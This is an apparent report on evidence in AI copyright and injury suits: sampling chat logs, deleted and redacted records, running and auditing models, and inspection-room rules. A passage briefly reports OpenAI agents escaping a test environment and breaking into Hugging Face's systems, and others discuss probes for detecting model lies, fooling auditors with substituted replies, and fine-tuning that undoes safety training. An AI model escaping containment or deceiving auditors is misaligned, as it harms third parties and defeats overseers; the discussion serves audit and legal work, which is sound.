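However, the publishers' own example was an Anthropic founder who had asked Claude for their lyrics, and a sample of any reasonable size is a poor way to find such records. If the founder had left ten of them among 500 million, even a random sample of 24.5 million would include at least one only about 40% of the time. A search of the founder's account would find all ten.

### Fixed days or random records

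The publishers wanted all the records from certain days before and after they sued. Anthropic wanted a random sample from the whole six months. Chen objected to choosing particular days because people use Claude differently on weekdays and weekends, the number of users was growing quickly, and product updates or marketing could distort any one day's records. The days around the filing were especially suspect because the publishers' investigators might have been testing Claude then.

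Her objections are sound for estimating a rate. Records from the same day also resemble one another, so reviewers learn less from a million of them than from a million scattered records, and the formula would overstate the estimate's precision. But reviewers can check a complete day for missing records by comparing it with the developer's usage figures, whereas with a random draw they have to trust the program that made it. The parties' dispute over bias does not address this practical advantage.

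Judge van Keulen ordered Anthropic to randomly select 2.5 million pairs of prompts and outputs from before the suit, up to 18 October 2023, and 2.5 million from after it. An equal split is a good way to see whether users' requests or Claude's replies changed, but it widens the margin of error for each half to 16%, because each has only 150 expected hits.

Anyone who wants an overall rate has to weight each period's rate by its share of the records. Suppose users asked for lyrics 100 times per million records before the suit and 50 times per million afterwards. A sample drawn equally from both periods would show 75 per million. But the first period lasted 27 days and the second 156, so if traffic was the same every day, the true overall rate would be about 57 per million.

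In the same order, the judge refused to make the publishers disclose the prompts they had tried before suing but had not relied on, treating them as the lawyers' protected work. The publishers had already produced the 4,659 pairs they did rely on. Anthropic wanted the failed attempts to show how many tries each success had taken, and it had a point, since a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone. The judge left Anthropic free to ask for specific facts later. The random sample therefore became the main evidence of how often ordinary users got lyrics.

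### From logs to a training corpus

Concord concerned output logs. The order mentions two training datasets only to let Anthropic keep them in the attorneys' eyes-only tier, and it sets no method for sampling them. The formula also works for a training corpus, but reviewers first have to decide what unit to sample.

Suppose a corpus contains a billion web pages of 1,000 tokens each and a million books of 100,000 tokens each. Books make up 0.1% of the documents and 9% of the tokens. Books will look negligible if reviewers draw documents at random, but if a program picks random token positions and displays the passage around each one, about one passage in 11 will come from a book. Document counts are better for estimating how many works a developer copied, and token counts are better for estimating how much those works contributed to training.

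Duplicates make it harder to estimate how many different articles a corpus contains. Suppose a random sample of five million documents from a corpus of one billion includes 1,000 copies of a newspaper's articles. The corpus then holds about 200,000 copies, but they could be 200,000 different articles or 5,000 articles with 40 copies each. Reviewers can tell which by checking the sample for repeats, since no article would appear more than once in the first case and about 85 would in the second.

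The mix of text in the stored files may also differ from the mix used in training. A training program often goes through some datasets several times and uses only part of others, according to proportions called mixture weights. If books make up 2% of the stored tokens, and the program reads them three times but reads only half of everything else, they make up 11% of the training. OpenAI's summary-judgment brief describes pretraining data that combined a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public index of billions of web pages, with new datasets of text from other websites. Both contained news articles. Reviewers who receive such files without the mixture weights can estimate how much news OpenAI stored, but not how much its models trained on.

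If the files are labelled by dataset, reviewers can sample each dataset separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose an expert in an injury suit is examining a corpus of a billion documents that includes a million posts from forums about self-harm. A simple random sample of 100,000 documents would contain only about 100 of those posts. The expert could instead draw 5,000 posts and 95,000 other documents, then weight each group's result by its share of the corpus. The developer's list of datasets has to be accurate, because harmful posts in an unlabelled web crawl would still be rare among the other documents.

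Reviewers can also search first and sample the results. If an index search for "suicide" returns five million passages, an expert could read 1,000 of them at random and estimate the share that encourage suicide to within about three percentage points. To check what the search missed, the expert could also sample the documents it did not return. If 3,000 of those contain nothing relevant, the rate is below 0.1% by the 3/n rule, but among a billion documents that could still leave up to a million relevant ones.

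### Testing whether deleted chats were different

A sample can represent only the records it is drawn from. ChatGPT users can delete their conversations, and in January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery in the New York suits against OpenAI, suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the evidence. The remaining chats would then make infringement look rarer than it was.

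On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete, and three days later, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June and called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because the chats were infringing.

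Judge Wang had also asked for a way to check whether the deleted chats were different. OpenAI's *[Proposed] Order re* (2025), filed on 6 June, used the Concord formula and proposed two random samples of five million rows each, from the month before 14 May. The "test" sample would come from all the chats. The "control" sample would exclude chats that users had deleted or held in ChatGPT's temporary mode. OpenAI would search both samples for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", and give the publishers only the number of hits for each term. The preservation order would end if the publishers did not report a material difference, or if the court decided the dispute in OpenAI's favour.

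The formula was a poor fit for this purpose because the Concord parties used it to estimate a single rate, and comparing two rates usually takes more data. The test sample also mixed the deleted chats with all the others, which made any difference harder to detect. Suppose a tenth of all chats were deleted or temporary, and they were twice as likely as the rest to contain a search term. The test sample's rate would then be only 10% higher than the control's. At a control rate of 60 hits per million, OpenAI would count about 330 hits against 300, and a gap that large arises by chance more than a fifth of the time. Comparing five million deleted chats directly with five million kept ones would give about 600 hits against 300, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

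The plan would have worked better for common terms. If a newspaper's name appeared once in every 1,000 rows, the counts would be about 5,500 and 5,000, a clear difference. But someone who asks about the news may well mention The New York Times without trying to get past its paywall. The draft also never defined a "material" difference. Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI chat sampling plan not statistically reliable, news outlets tell US court* that the publishers told the court the plan was not statistically reliable.

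The filed copy is undated and unsigned by Judge Wang, so it shows only what OpenAI proposed. OpenAI carried out some version of the comparison, because she had already told the parties to begin in a separate order of 29 May. The publishers' later court papers describe the comparison, but the results are redacted in the public version.

### The 20 million chats

The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). ABA Journal reported that in July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers accepted 20 million as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI said it drew the conversations at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. It left out business accounts and the API, the service through which other companies'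 software uses its models.

Regurgitation turned out to be about 50 times rarer than the rate the parties assumed for lyric requests in Concord, so the sample was much less precise than the formula suggested. At the assumed rate, 20 million chats would give 1,200 hits and a margin of 5.7%, and 120 million would give a margin of 2.3%, which would make OpenAI's offer look generous.

OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the relevant chats. Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required all 20 million. She wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly cited Concord in arguing about the size of the sample, but had not explained why she should ignore a later ruling in which the same court made Anthropic produce its whole sample. OpenAI (2025) responded in a letter a week later that it had cited Concord only on size. That is a fair argument, but producing only the relevant chats would have made a representative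 sample of little use to the publishers, who need the chats without hits to check the denominator when calculating how often hits occur.

OpenAI's expert found only 24 verbatim outputs, so the margin of error is about 40%, and the true rate probably lies between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. That is roughly 8,000 to 18,000 chats with verbatim copying in every ten billion. Both sides can describe this result accurately, OpenAI as a tiny rate and the publishers as likely thousands of copies.

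OpenAI's brief also gives much lower rates from some of the publishers' experts. The 0.000002% rate for The Intercept can't be a share of 20 million chats, because that would be less than half a chat. The expert must have used a larger set of logs or counted something smaller than a conversation, such as single replies. In the authors' cases, OpenAI puts the rate of copying from books at no more than 0.00007% of logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026). To compare these rates, a court needs to know what each expert counted and what total they divided it by.

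In an injury case, sampling whole conversations would work better than sampling separate prompt-output pairs, as in Concord, because a harmful exchange can build up over many messages. An expert might go further and ask for every conversation from randomly chosen users. Chen's declaration lists this type of design, cluster sampling, among the standard techniques. It is less efficient than a simple random sample of messages because one person's messages tend to be alike. If each user contributes 50 messages, and the correlation between messages from the same user is 0.1, the expert needs almost six times as many messages for the same margin of error. The expert should also sample each version of the model separately. The family still needs all of the harmed person's own conversations.

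### Deletion, substitution and redaction

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. In part of the motion, they accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its training data. Much of the rest concerns the sample of 20 million chats. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the preservation order, including more than a million chats chosen for the sample, which it replaced with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say these replacements make up about 10% of the sample.

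Replacing a tenth of a random sample does little harm if the missing chats resemble the rest. The replacements could have halved the number of verbatim outputs only if the two million missing chats contained at least 24 such outputs, roughly ten times the rate among the other chats. That seems unlikely if the deletions were random, but possible if users who copied articles were especially likely to delete their chats.

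The publishers' narrower complaint is harder to dismiss. They say the changes left too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages while answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The 20 million chats are their main evidence for separate claims about that process. If the missing chats were disproportionately of this type, an expert could not get a reliable rate for such chats from those that remained, however large the whole sample was.

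A still larger gap existed before OpenAI drew any sample. According to the motion, OpenAI had deleted billions of consumer chats and virtually all its API logs since the first newspaper sued. The share of chats deleted is redacted in the court papers, so outsiders can't estimate the effect. If, for example, the deleted chats made up a third of the total and had four times the rate of copying, the overall rate would be twice the rate among the surviving chats.

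Redaction caused a different kind of error. OpenAI had promised to remove personal details, and did so using an AI tool with extra redaction layers of its own. The sample it produced in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week later, but the publishers say it still hid many of their names and web domains. A program can't match a redacted domain, so an expert would undercount hits. If redaction hid a third of them, 24 recorded hits would mean 36 actual hits, and a larger sample with the same redactions would have the same error.

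A protocol could prevent much of this argument. The developer could copy each record to separate storage on the day a program selects it, and keep the list of record numbers. It could also randomly draw a reserve list in advance to replace files it cannot read. The reviewers could test the redaction tool on a few thousand made-up chats containing their search terms before the developer runs it on millions of real ones.

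### The further logs and the sanctions dispute

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her order, in which she told the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details in light of her rulings on the first sample. The publishers say OpenAI had assembled these collections for its own studies of regurgitation and had removed the personal information from the larger one by June 2023.

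According to the motion, OpenAI said in May 2026 that the 78 million logs had been on the publishers' inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers had spent months asking for a dataset that was apparently already on the machine. A labelled manifest would have shown that it was there.

The extra 88 million logs predate OpenAI's regurgitation filter, Bloomberg Law reported, so experts would expect more copying in them than in the later chats. The publishers say these logs contain no chats that used retrieval. OpenAI had argued against producing them, partly because it said they were unrepresentative and incomplete. An expert could use them to find examples of copying or, if OpenAI's staff selected them at random, to estimate the rate of copying before the filter. A single rate calculated from these logs and the 20 million together would not describe either group.

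The publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats for any purpose, to treat substantial copying in the logs as proven, and to tell the jury so. They also asked for their legal costs. They would still use the sample themselves, but only to show how ChatGPT handles their articles, not as representative data. This position can be consistent because even a badly biased sample can contain a real example of copying.

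OpenAI opposed the motion in mid-August. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on an unprecedented production. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reported that OpenAI also argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and based their request on routine discovery practices. OpenAI still cited the 24 hits in its summary-judgment brief of 4 September, so the court had evidently not barred it from using the sample by then.

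## Hardware and access for running a large model

An expert has to run a model to find out how it would answer prompts that nobody sent, or how often it would repeat a reply it gave once, because chat logs cannot show either. Running a large commercial model requires a cluster of expensive processors. The expert's findings depend on how much of the model's calculation the developer lets them see.

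### Fitting the model into memory

Engineers measure a model's size by the number of its parameters, also called weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The processors that run such models, called accelerators, work fast only on data in their own memory, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of it. Holding the weights alone therefore takes at least 25 accelerators of that type.

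The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The amount depends on the model's design. At a quarter of a megabyte per token, a 10,000-token conversation takes 2.5 gigabytes. Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so a developer would probably set aside four servers. Their 32 accelerators have 2,560 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 220 such conversations at once after the model is loaded.

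Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 shrinks the weights to 500 gigabytes. Seven accelerators could hold them, so one server would be enough. Eight newer accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each can hold the uncompressed model.

Compression is useful for that reason, but it can change the behaviour the expert came to test. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a typical program divides the weights into small groups, chooses 16 values for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest one. If the values are 0.1 apart, 0.23 becomes 0.2. Together, these rounding errors shift the probability of every possible next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the shift can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. For example, a reply that would have opened with a refusal might open with an offer to help.

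Word-for-word copying is especially sensitive to compression because the model has to reproduce every token correctly. If each correct token in a 200-token passage has a 99% probability, the model reproduces the whole passage about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If compression lowers that probability to 98%, the chance falls below 2%. But some companies serve compressed models to the public, and in those cases it would be a mistake to test the uncompressed weights. The protocol should require the same precision that users got.

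### Speed and rent

A model of the simplest design uses all its weights to write each token, so its speed depends on how fast the accelerators can read their memory. With two terabytes of weights spread over 32 accelerators, each holds about 62 gigabytes. An accelerator that reads 3.35 terabytes a second takes 19 milliseconds to read that much, which limits a single conversation to about 53 tokens a second. But the accelerators can apply each weight to many conversations at once. With 100 conversations running, the cluster could write about 5,300 tokens a second, or 38,000 replies of 500 tokens an hour. Reading prompts and moving data between accelerators also take time, so 15,000 replies an hour is a more cautious estimate. Many recent models are faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but all the weights still have to be in memory.

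Cloud companies charged roughly $3 an hour for an 80-gigabyte accelerator in 2025. At that rate, the cluster costs $96 an hour, or about $16,000 a week. It would run 2.5 million prompts in that week, at about 0.6 cents each.

Some tests need far fewer prompts. OpenAI has said the Times made "tens of thousands of attempts" to get the copied articles shown in an exhibit to its complaint, according to The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*. The cluster could run that many in an afternoon. But the 250 million prompts that the news publishers' experts later tried would take almost two years on the cluster and cost $1.6 million, or take a week on 100 such clusters. The models the experts tested may have been smaller and faster.

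### The $15,000 cap

In late 2024, OpenAI and the news publishers suing it disagreed over the cost of testing its models. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI proposed letting the publishers' expert query the models in a controlled environment. OpenAI would provide $15,000 worth of queries at retail prices and charge half price for any more. The Times estimated that it needed $800,000 worth, so the publishers would have paid OpenAI about $390,000.

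How much testing $15,000 buys depends heavily on the model. GPT-4's original list price was $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so a 500-token prompt with a 500-token reply cost 4.5 cents, and the cap would have covered about 330,000 such exchanges. GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, cost less than a hundredth as much, so the cap would have covered 40 million.

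Retail prices also overstate the burden on the developer, because they normally cover research, staff and profit as well as computing. At GPT-4's list price, $800,000 would have bought about 18 million prompts, which would cost around $115,000 to run at the rental cost above. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but a judge could reasonably ask for a developer's actual costs before accepting a cap based on its price list.

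According to a March 2025 motion by Daily News (2025) and the other news plaintiffs, the court directed OpenAI to provide one week of free searches instead of a budget, and the publishers inspected OpenAI's commercial models on those terms. This is one side's account, but the plaintiffs gave it to the court that issued the order.

The publishers avoided the charges, but the value of a free week depends on how fast the developer lets them send prompts. At one prompt a second, they could send about 600,000 in the week. The cluster described above could answer four times as many. A protocol with a time limit should also set a minimum speed and pause the time limit if the system fails.

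### What each level of access can show

The usual terms for access to a model come from research on AI audits. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which an auditor can only send prompts and read replies, from white-box access to everything inside the model. Grey-box access gives the auditor some internal information, such as token probabilities. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code and internal test results, the kind reviewers mostly get in the copyright cases.

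| What the expert gets | What it can show | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | What the model writes, and how often | Rare replies may take millions of attempts to find |
| Token probabilities | The chance of a particular reply | The figure leaves out filters and other parts of the product |
| Internal activations | Whether the model's calculations reflect something its reply doesn't mention | A detection method may fail on unfamiliar cases |
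| Gradients | Which words most affected a reply, and which prompts cause failures | The prompts may be ones no user would type |
| Fine-tuning | Hidden abilities, and whether a change in training would have helped | The expert is now testing a different model |

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests often miss rare failures because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. An auditor also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

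By contrast, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and argues that it exposes fewer secrets, works for any type of model and gives evidence of how the system would behave in practice. The last point matters in court because a user sees only the replies. An expert can establish a good deal about what a product did from prompts and replies alone, but needs more to determine why it did so or whether the developer could have prevented it.

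Token probabilities are probably the most useful addition for a copyright plaintiff. If a model gives each correct token of a 200-token passage a 93% probability, its chance of producing the whole passage is about one in two million. An expert who only sampled replies would need around two million attempts to see the passage once. With token probabilities, the expert can calculate that chance by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the 200 probabilities. A developer could use the same method to show that the model is extremely unlikely to copy a particular passage.

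Activations are the numbers a model passes from one layer of its calculations to the next. An expert can train a small program, called a probe, to find patterns in them. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. The model's replies can provide only examples for or against this suspicion. If a probe can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the activations, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model isn't adapting its answers.

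Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much activations help in detecting lies by four open-weight language models. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations averaged 0.90. Probes trained with activations from one layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and reached 0.98 with 3,000. Using more layers improved the scores very little.

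The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training transcripts. Even with full access and all the data, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. If an expert relied on a probe to testify that a chatbot had deceived someone, the other side could fairly demand proof that the probe worked on that kind of deception.

Reviewers may also want to know whether the replies are genuine, since the developer controls the server. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, and full internal access raised the average score to only about 0.7. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so these numbers may not apply to a chatbot. An expert could try testing a chatbot against old output logs, since the version that produced the logged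 replies should usually give them higher probabilities than another version would.

Gradients measure how much a small change in one number would change the result of a calculation. An expert can use them to estimate which words in a message most influenced a reply, or to adjust a prompt step by step until the model fails. Casper and colleagues explain that the second method often produces unintelligible prompts that people would almost never find by hand. Such prompts are useful to a security auditor but are weak evidence of what a developer should have expected from ordinary users.

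Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. In an injury suit, it might be more useful for a family's expert to fine-tune the model on safer replies and check whether harmful ones become rarer. In many US product liability cases, plaintiffs have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and this experiment could help them do so. The expert would also have to check that the altered model still did its other work well, because the developer would raise any loss of performance.

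### How much access outsiders get

Developers rarely give outside evaluators this much access voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to prompts and replies. Evaluators also get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

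Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The news publishers' free week therefore suited experts who arrived with prompts ready. An expert in an injury suit who had to learn how a product worked before designing a test would need longer.

Voluntary access can be narrow even after a serious incident, as a 2026 investigation of OpenAI shows. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Plaintiffs are better placed because they can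 ask a judge to overrule a developer that refuses access.

Before going to the judge, the two sides could trade one kind of access for another. Goyal and colleagues found that this works for some questions. When they measured the gap between small classifiers' average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger probe reduced the error much more than internal access did. They attribute this to the fact that the question was about outputs. A publisher that wants to know how often a model repeats its articles is also asking about outputs, so it could sensibly give up access to activations in return for more prompts.

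*Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that a language model with a calculator completed a routine audit of clinical prediction networks by querying them, without needing their weights. However, the model reported the networks' random noise and training quirks as faithfully as the patterns that researchers had planted, so someone still had to decide which findings mattered. Simple scripts did just as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for.

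### Making a test repeatable

A test result is easy to attack if the other side's expert can't repeat it. Both experts first need the same model version, and a product's name doesn't identify it. In February 2025, Microsoft's consultants told experts for Daily News and other publishers that the output logs under discussion came only from a version of the Copilot chatbot that Microsoft had retired in October 2024. The publishers told the court that Microsoft considered the replacement, also called Copilot, a different product and refused to provide evidence about it.

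The models at issue in a lawsuit are often retired versions. In the authors' suit against OpenAI, Judge Stein struck allegations about newer models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but kept claims about models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, according to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Authors’ Copyright Suit Against OpenAI Advance*. Storing two terabytes of an old model's weights in the cloud costs only about $40 a month. The developer should also keep the software that ran the model, because a newer program may process the same weights slightly differently.

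A chatbot also has parts outside its weights. Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's first message. Charnock and colleagues note that seeing this prompt can help an evaluator tell whether a model was unable to answer or was instructed not to. Separate filters may block a message or a reply. If the product searches the web, the developer needs to save the pages it retrieved, because the same search may return different text a week later.

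Parties may disagree about whether to test the whole product or the model alone. The publishers asked to inspect Deucalion, an OpenAI model that Microsoft had fine-tuned for the older Copilot. Microsoft objected that users had reached Deucalion only through other layers of software. The publishers replied that testing the model directly would reveal how much of their work it had memorised, regardless of what users saw.

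The publishers' argument makes sense for a claim that the weights themselves contain copies. It is weaker in an injury suit, where a test without the filters could make a product look more dangerous than it was. An expert in such a suit should test the full product first, then repeat the test without the filters to see whether they made a difference.

Sampling settings also affect the results. Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely ones. Suppose one token has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and the only alternative has 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, the likelier token's chance rises to 88%, and at zero the model always chooses it. An expert who tests at zero may therefore never see a reply that about one user in four received at a temperature of 1.

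The random choices come from a number generator that starts from a value called a seed. If the software logs the seed, another expert can reproduce the choices. The output may still differ, because rounding differences like those in repeated training runs can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Running each prompt many times and reporting a rate is safer. By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a harmful reply put the rate below about 3%.

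The other side also needs the prompts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the Times's exhibit, and for permission to depose the consultant who worked on it. Once reviewers rely on a result in court, their opponent has a strong case for seeing what produced it.

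### Protecting the weights while the model runs

A developer can encrypt weights in storage, but ordinary accelerators have to work on them unencrypted. The usual protection is to keep the weights on servers that reviewers can query but not browse. Casper and colleagues call one version of this "de facto" white-box access, in which an expert can run any analysis on the model through an interface, including fine-tuning, but can't copy the weights. They also describe a system in which auditors write tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

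A limit on outgoing data provides a second barrier. At 15,000 replies an hour, 500 tokens a reply and four bytes a token, an expert's results come to 30 megabytes an hour. If the limit is set at that rate, copying two terabytes of weights would take more than seven years. The developer would have time to detect a theft, because a month of copying would yield only about 1% of the model.

Deeper access makes such a limit harder to apply. A model with a 200,000-token vocabulary calculates a probability for every token in it at each step. At two bytes per probability, a 500-token reply generates 200 megabytes, and 15,000 replies generate three terabytes. A connection that could carry this in an hour could carry the weights in 40 minutes. A full set of gradients can be as large as the weights. The expert should therefore do the analysis inside the environment and take out only summaries, such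 as the probability of each tested passage.

A small amount of internal data can also reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture. Casper and colleagues warn that some products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights, but that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk. Banning weight exports is therefore not enough, and the two sides need a way to resolve disputes over particular requests. Trusted hardware, or a rule that the server runs only approved code, could reduce the risk further.

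*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) recommends on-site testing over remote testing because remote evaluators add opportunities for theft. For instance, someone might trick them into giving up a password, or they might accidentally publish the server's access key. The paper also describes on-site evaluation as difficult at present, mainly because countries may refuse to admit foreign inspectors. A US court with authority over both parties seldom has that problem. For remote testing, Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and give each evaluator only the access their work requires.

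Under these protections, the developer's staff have to operate the servers and may have to approve unusual tests, so an expert can lose part of a short inspection waiting for them. A developer that insists on running the equipment should have to provide an engineer for the whole inspection.

### Testing a model in an injury suit

OpenAI, Character Technologies and Google have all faced claims that chatbots caused psychological harm. Raine v. OpenAI and Garcia v. Character Technologies both concern teenagers who died by suicide. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, a scholar named Sag said he "absolutely" expected such suits to bring requests for chat logs like those in the copyright cases. Logs would show how a chatbot responded to other users, but the family would also want to know whether its replies to their child were a fluke.

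To estimate how likely a harmful reply was, an expert could load the actual conversation up to a chosen message and have the same version of the model write the next reply 1,000 times. Starting again from the first message would work badly, because one different early reply would change the rest of the conversation. The expert would also need the system prompt from that date and anything the product had remembered from earlier conversations. If the harmful reply came up 400 times, the developer would struggle to call it an accident. If it never came up, either the reply was very rare or the expert had not reproduced the original conditions.

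Testing 300 points in a conversation this way takes 300,000 replies, or 20 hours on the cluster described above, though long conversations would slow it down. Comparing four versions of the model would take 80 hours, which fits within the week the news publishers received and costs under $8,000 at the same rental price. An injury plaintiff may need much less computing than a publisher with millions of articles, but is harmed more if the developer has deleted one old version.

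Comparing versions could be particularly valuable where a family alleges that the developer loosened its safety rules. The expert could run the same conversation through the versions before and after the change and measure how often each encouraged self-harm. A large difference would be good evidence that the change made the product more dangerous. It would not prove that the change caused the death, and the developer could object that the person might have written different messages in response to a different model.

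## Logs, notes and what may leave the room

An expert who finds a copied passage in a review room has to get it out of the room before a judge can read it, and the developer is the first to decide whether to release it. The inspection terms in the Bartz plaintiffs and Anthropic's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025) cover each step.

Suppose an expert finds four paragraphs of an author's novel in a file of web text. She can note this by hand or on a separate computer that Anthropic lends her. She may identify the file and describe its contents, but she may not copy the paragraphs into her notes. At the end of the day, she copies the notes to a drive while Anthropic supervises. The notes carry the same confidentiality label as the training data, so she can show them only to people cleared to see the data.

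To get the paragraphs out, she saves them on the secured computer in a folder named "Print Request", with the filename, path and line numbers at the top. Some formats, such as Parquet, have no line numbers, so the terms allow any other identifier for the passage, such as a row number. She then tells Anthropic that the request is ready. Anthropic adds a confidentiality label and a Bates number, a serial number that lets everyone in a lawsuit cite the same page, and sends the authors' lawyers an electronic copy. The word "print" is left over from source-code cases.

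Anthropic has five business days to produce the pages or object that the request is excessive, unjustified or not for a permitted purpose. If it objects, the two sides must discuss it within three business days, and if they can't agree, the authors can go to the judge. A request made on a Monday could take until Thursday of the following week to reach the judge, who has no deadline. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved similar terms in March 2025 for data that Microsoft used to train OpenAI's models after pretraining. Those terms give Microsoft seven business days, so a dispute could take two weeks to reach the judge.

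If a script fills the folder, the five days start only when Anthropic notifies the reviewers that the script has finished. Anthropic must notify them "promptly", but the terms don't define the word.

Once the lawyers have the pages, they can quote them in a brief or an expert's report. The confidentiality label doesn't automatically keep a quoted passage out of the public record. In the Concord suit over song lyrics, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that a party that wants a filing sealed must separately show good cause or compelling reasons. Anthropic might find it hard to make that showing for four paragraphs of a published novel, but easier for the path of the file that contained them.

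### A million matches and a page limit

Protective orders in patent cases often cap printouts of source code, sometimes at a few hundred pages. A cap suits those cases because the dispute is usually about a few functions, but it works badly for training data because a copyright plaintiff has to show how many works the developer copied as well as give examples. The Bartz terms allow for this difference by providing that any limit on printing source code "will not necessarily be the same" for training data.

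By November 2024, the news publishers suing OpenAI had found millions of their works in its data. A list of one million matches, with a path, line number and match score for each, would fill 20,000 pages at 50 lines a page. Adding half a page of text for each match would make it more than 500,000 pages. As a data file, the list without the text would be only about 200 megabytes.

The reviewers can't easily take such a list out as notes. The Microsoft order expressly allows them to record hits, file sizes and match scores, but they must type their notes on a separate computer. At ten seconds a row, a million rows would take nearly 2,800 hours to type. The list therefore has to go through the print procedure, which covers "reasonable" portions of the data in Bartz and "reasonable and limited" portions under the Microsoft order.

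A developer could fairly object to releasing a million file paths, because the paths could reveal which websites it used and in what proportions. The two sides could avoid that problem by setting a different limit for each kind of output. Reviewers could take out totals for each dataset freely. They could also take out the list of matches with a random code in place of each path, while the key to the codes stayed in the room. They could then take out the full text of 1,000 matches chosen at random. If the expert confirmed that all 1,000 were real copies, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the matches on the whole list were false. At half a page each, the passages would fill 500 pages, which some source-code limits would allow.

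An injury plaintiff might need fewer pages but more complete ones. An expert showing how a developer trained a chatbot to answer distressed users would need whole conversations from the fine-tuning data. Five hundred examples would be less than 2% of a fine-tuning set the size of the one Meta used for Llama 2.

### What the machines can record

| Record | What it can help to establish | What the developer could learn from it |
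|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit times | Who was in the room before a leak | Which experts are working on the case, and how much |
| Video from outside the room | Whether someone photographed the screen | Little, unless the camera can read the screen |
| Commands | How the expert got a result, so that someone else can repeat it | The expert's method, including attempts that failed |
| Search terms | Whether a search could have found a given work | Which works or theories the reviewers care about |
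| Files opened | Whether someone read far more than the case required | Which results the reviewers examined closely |
| Exports | What left the room, and when | Which evidence the reviewers expect to use |

Besides the sign-in log, the Bartz and Microsoft terms create a record of exports through the print procedure. Both sets of terms let the developer watch from outside the room for copying, but neither mentions video recordings or logs of commands, search terms or opened files.

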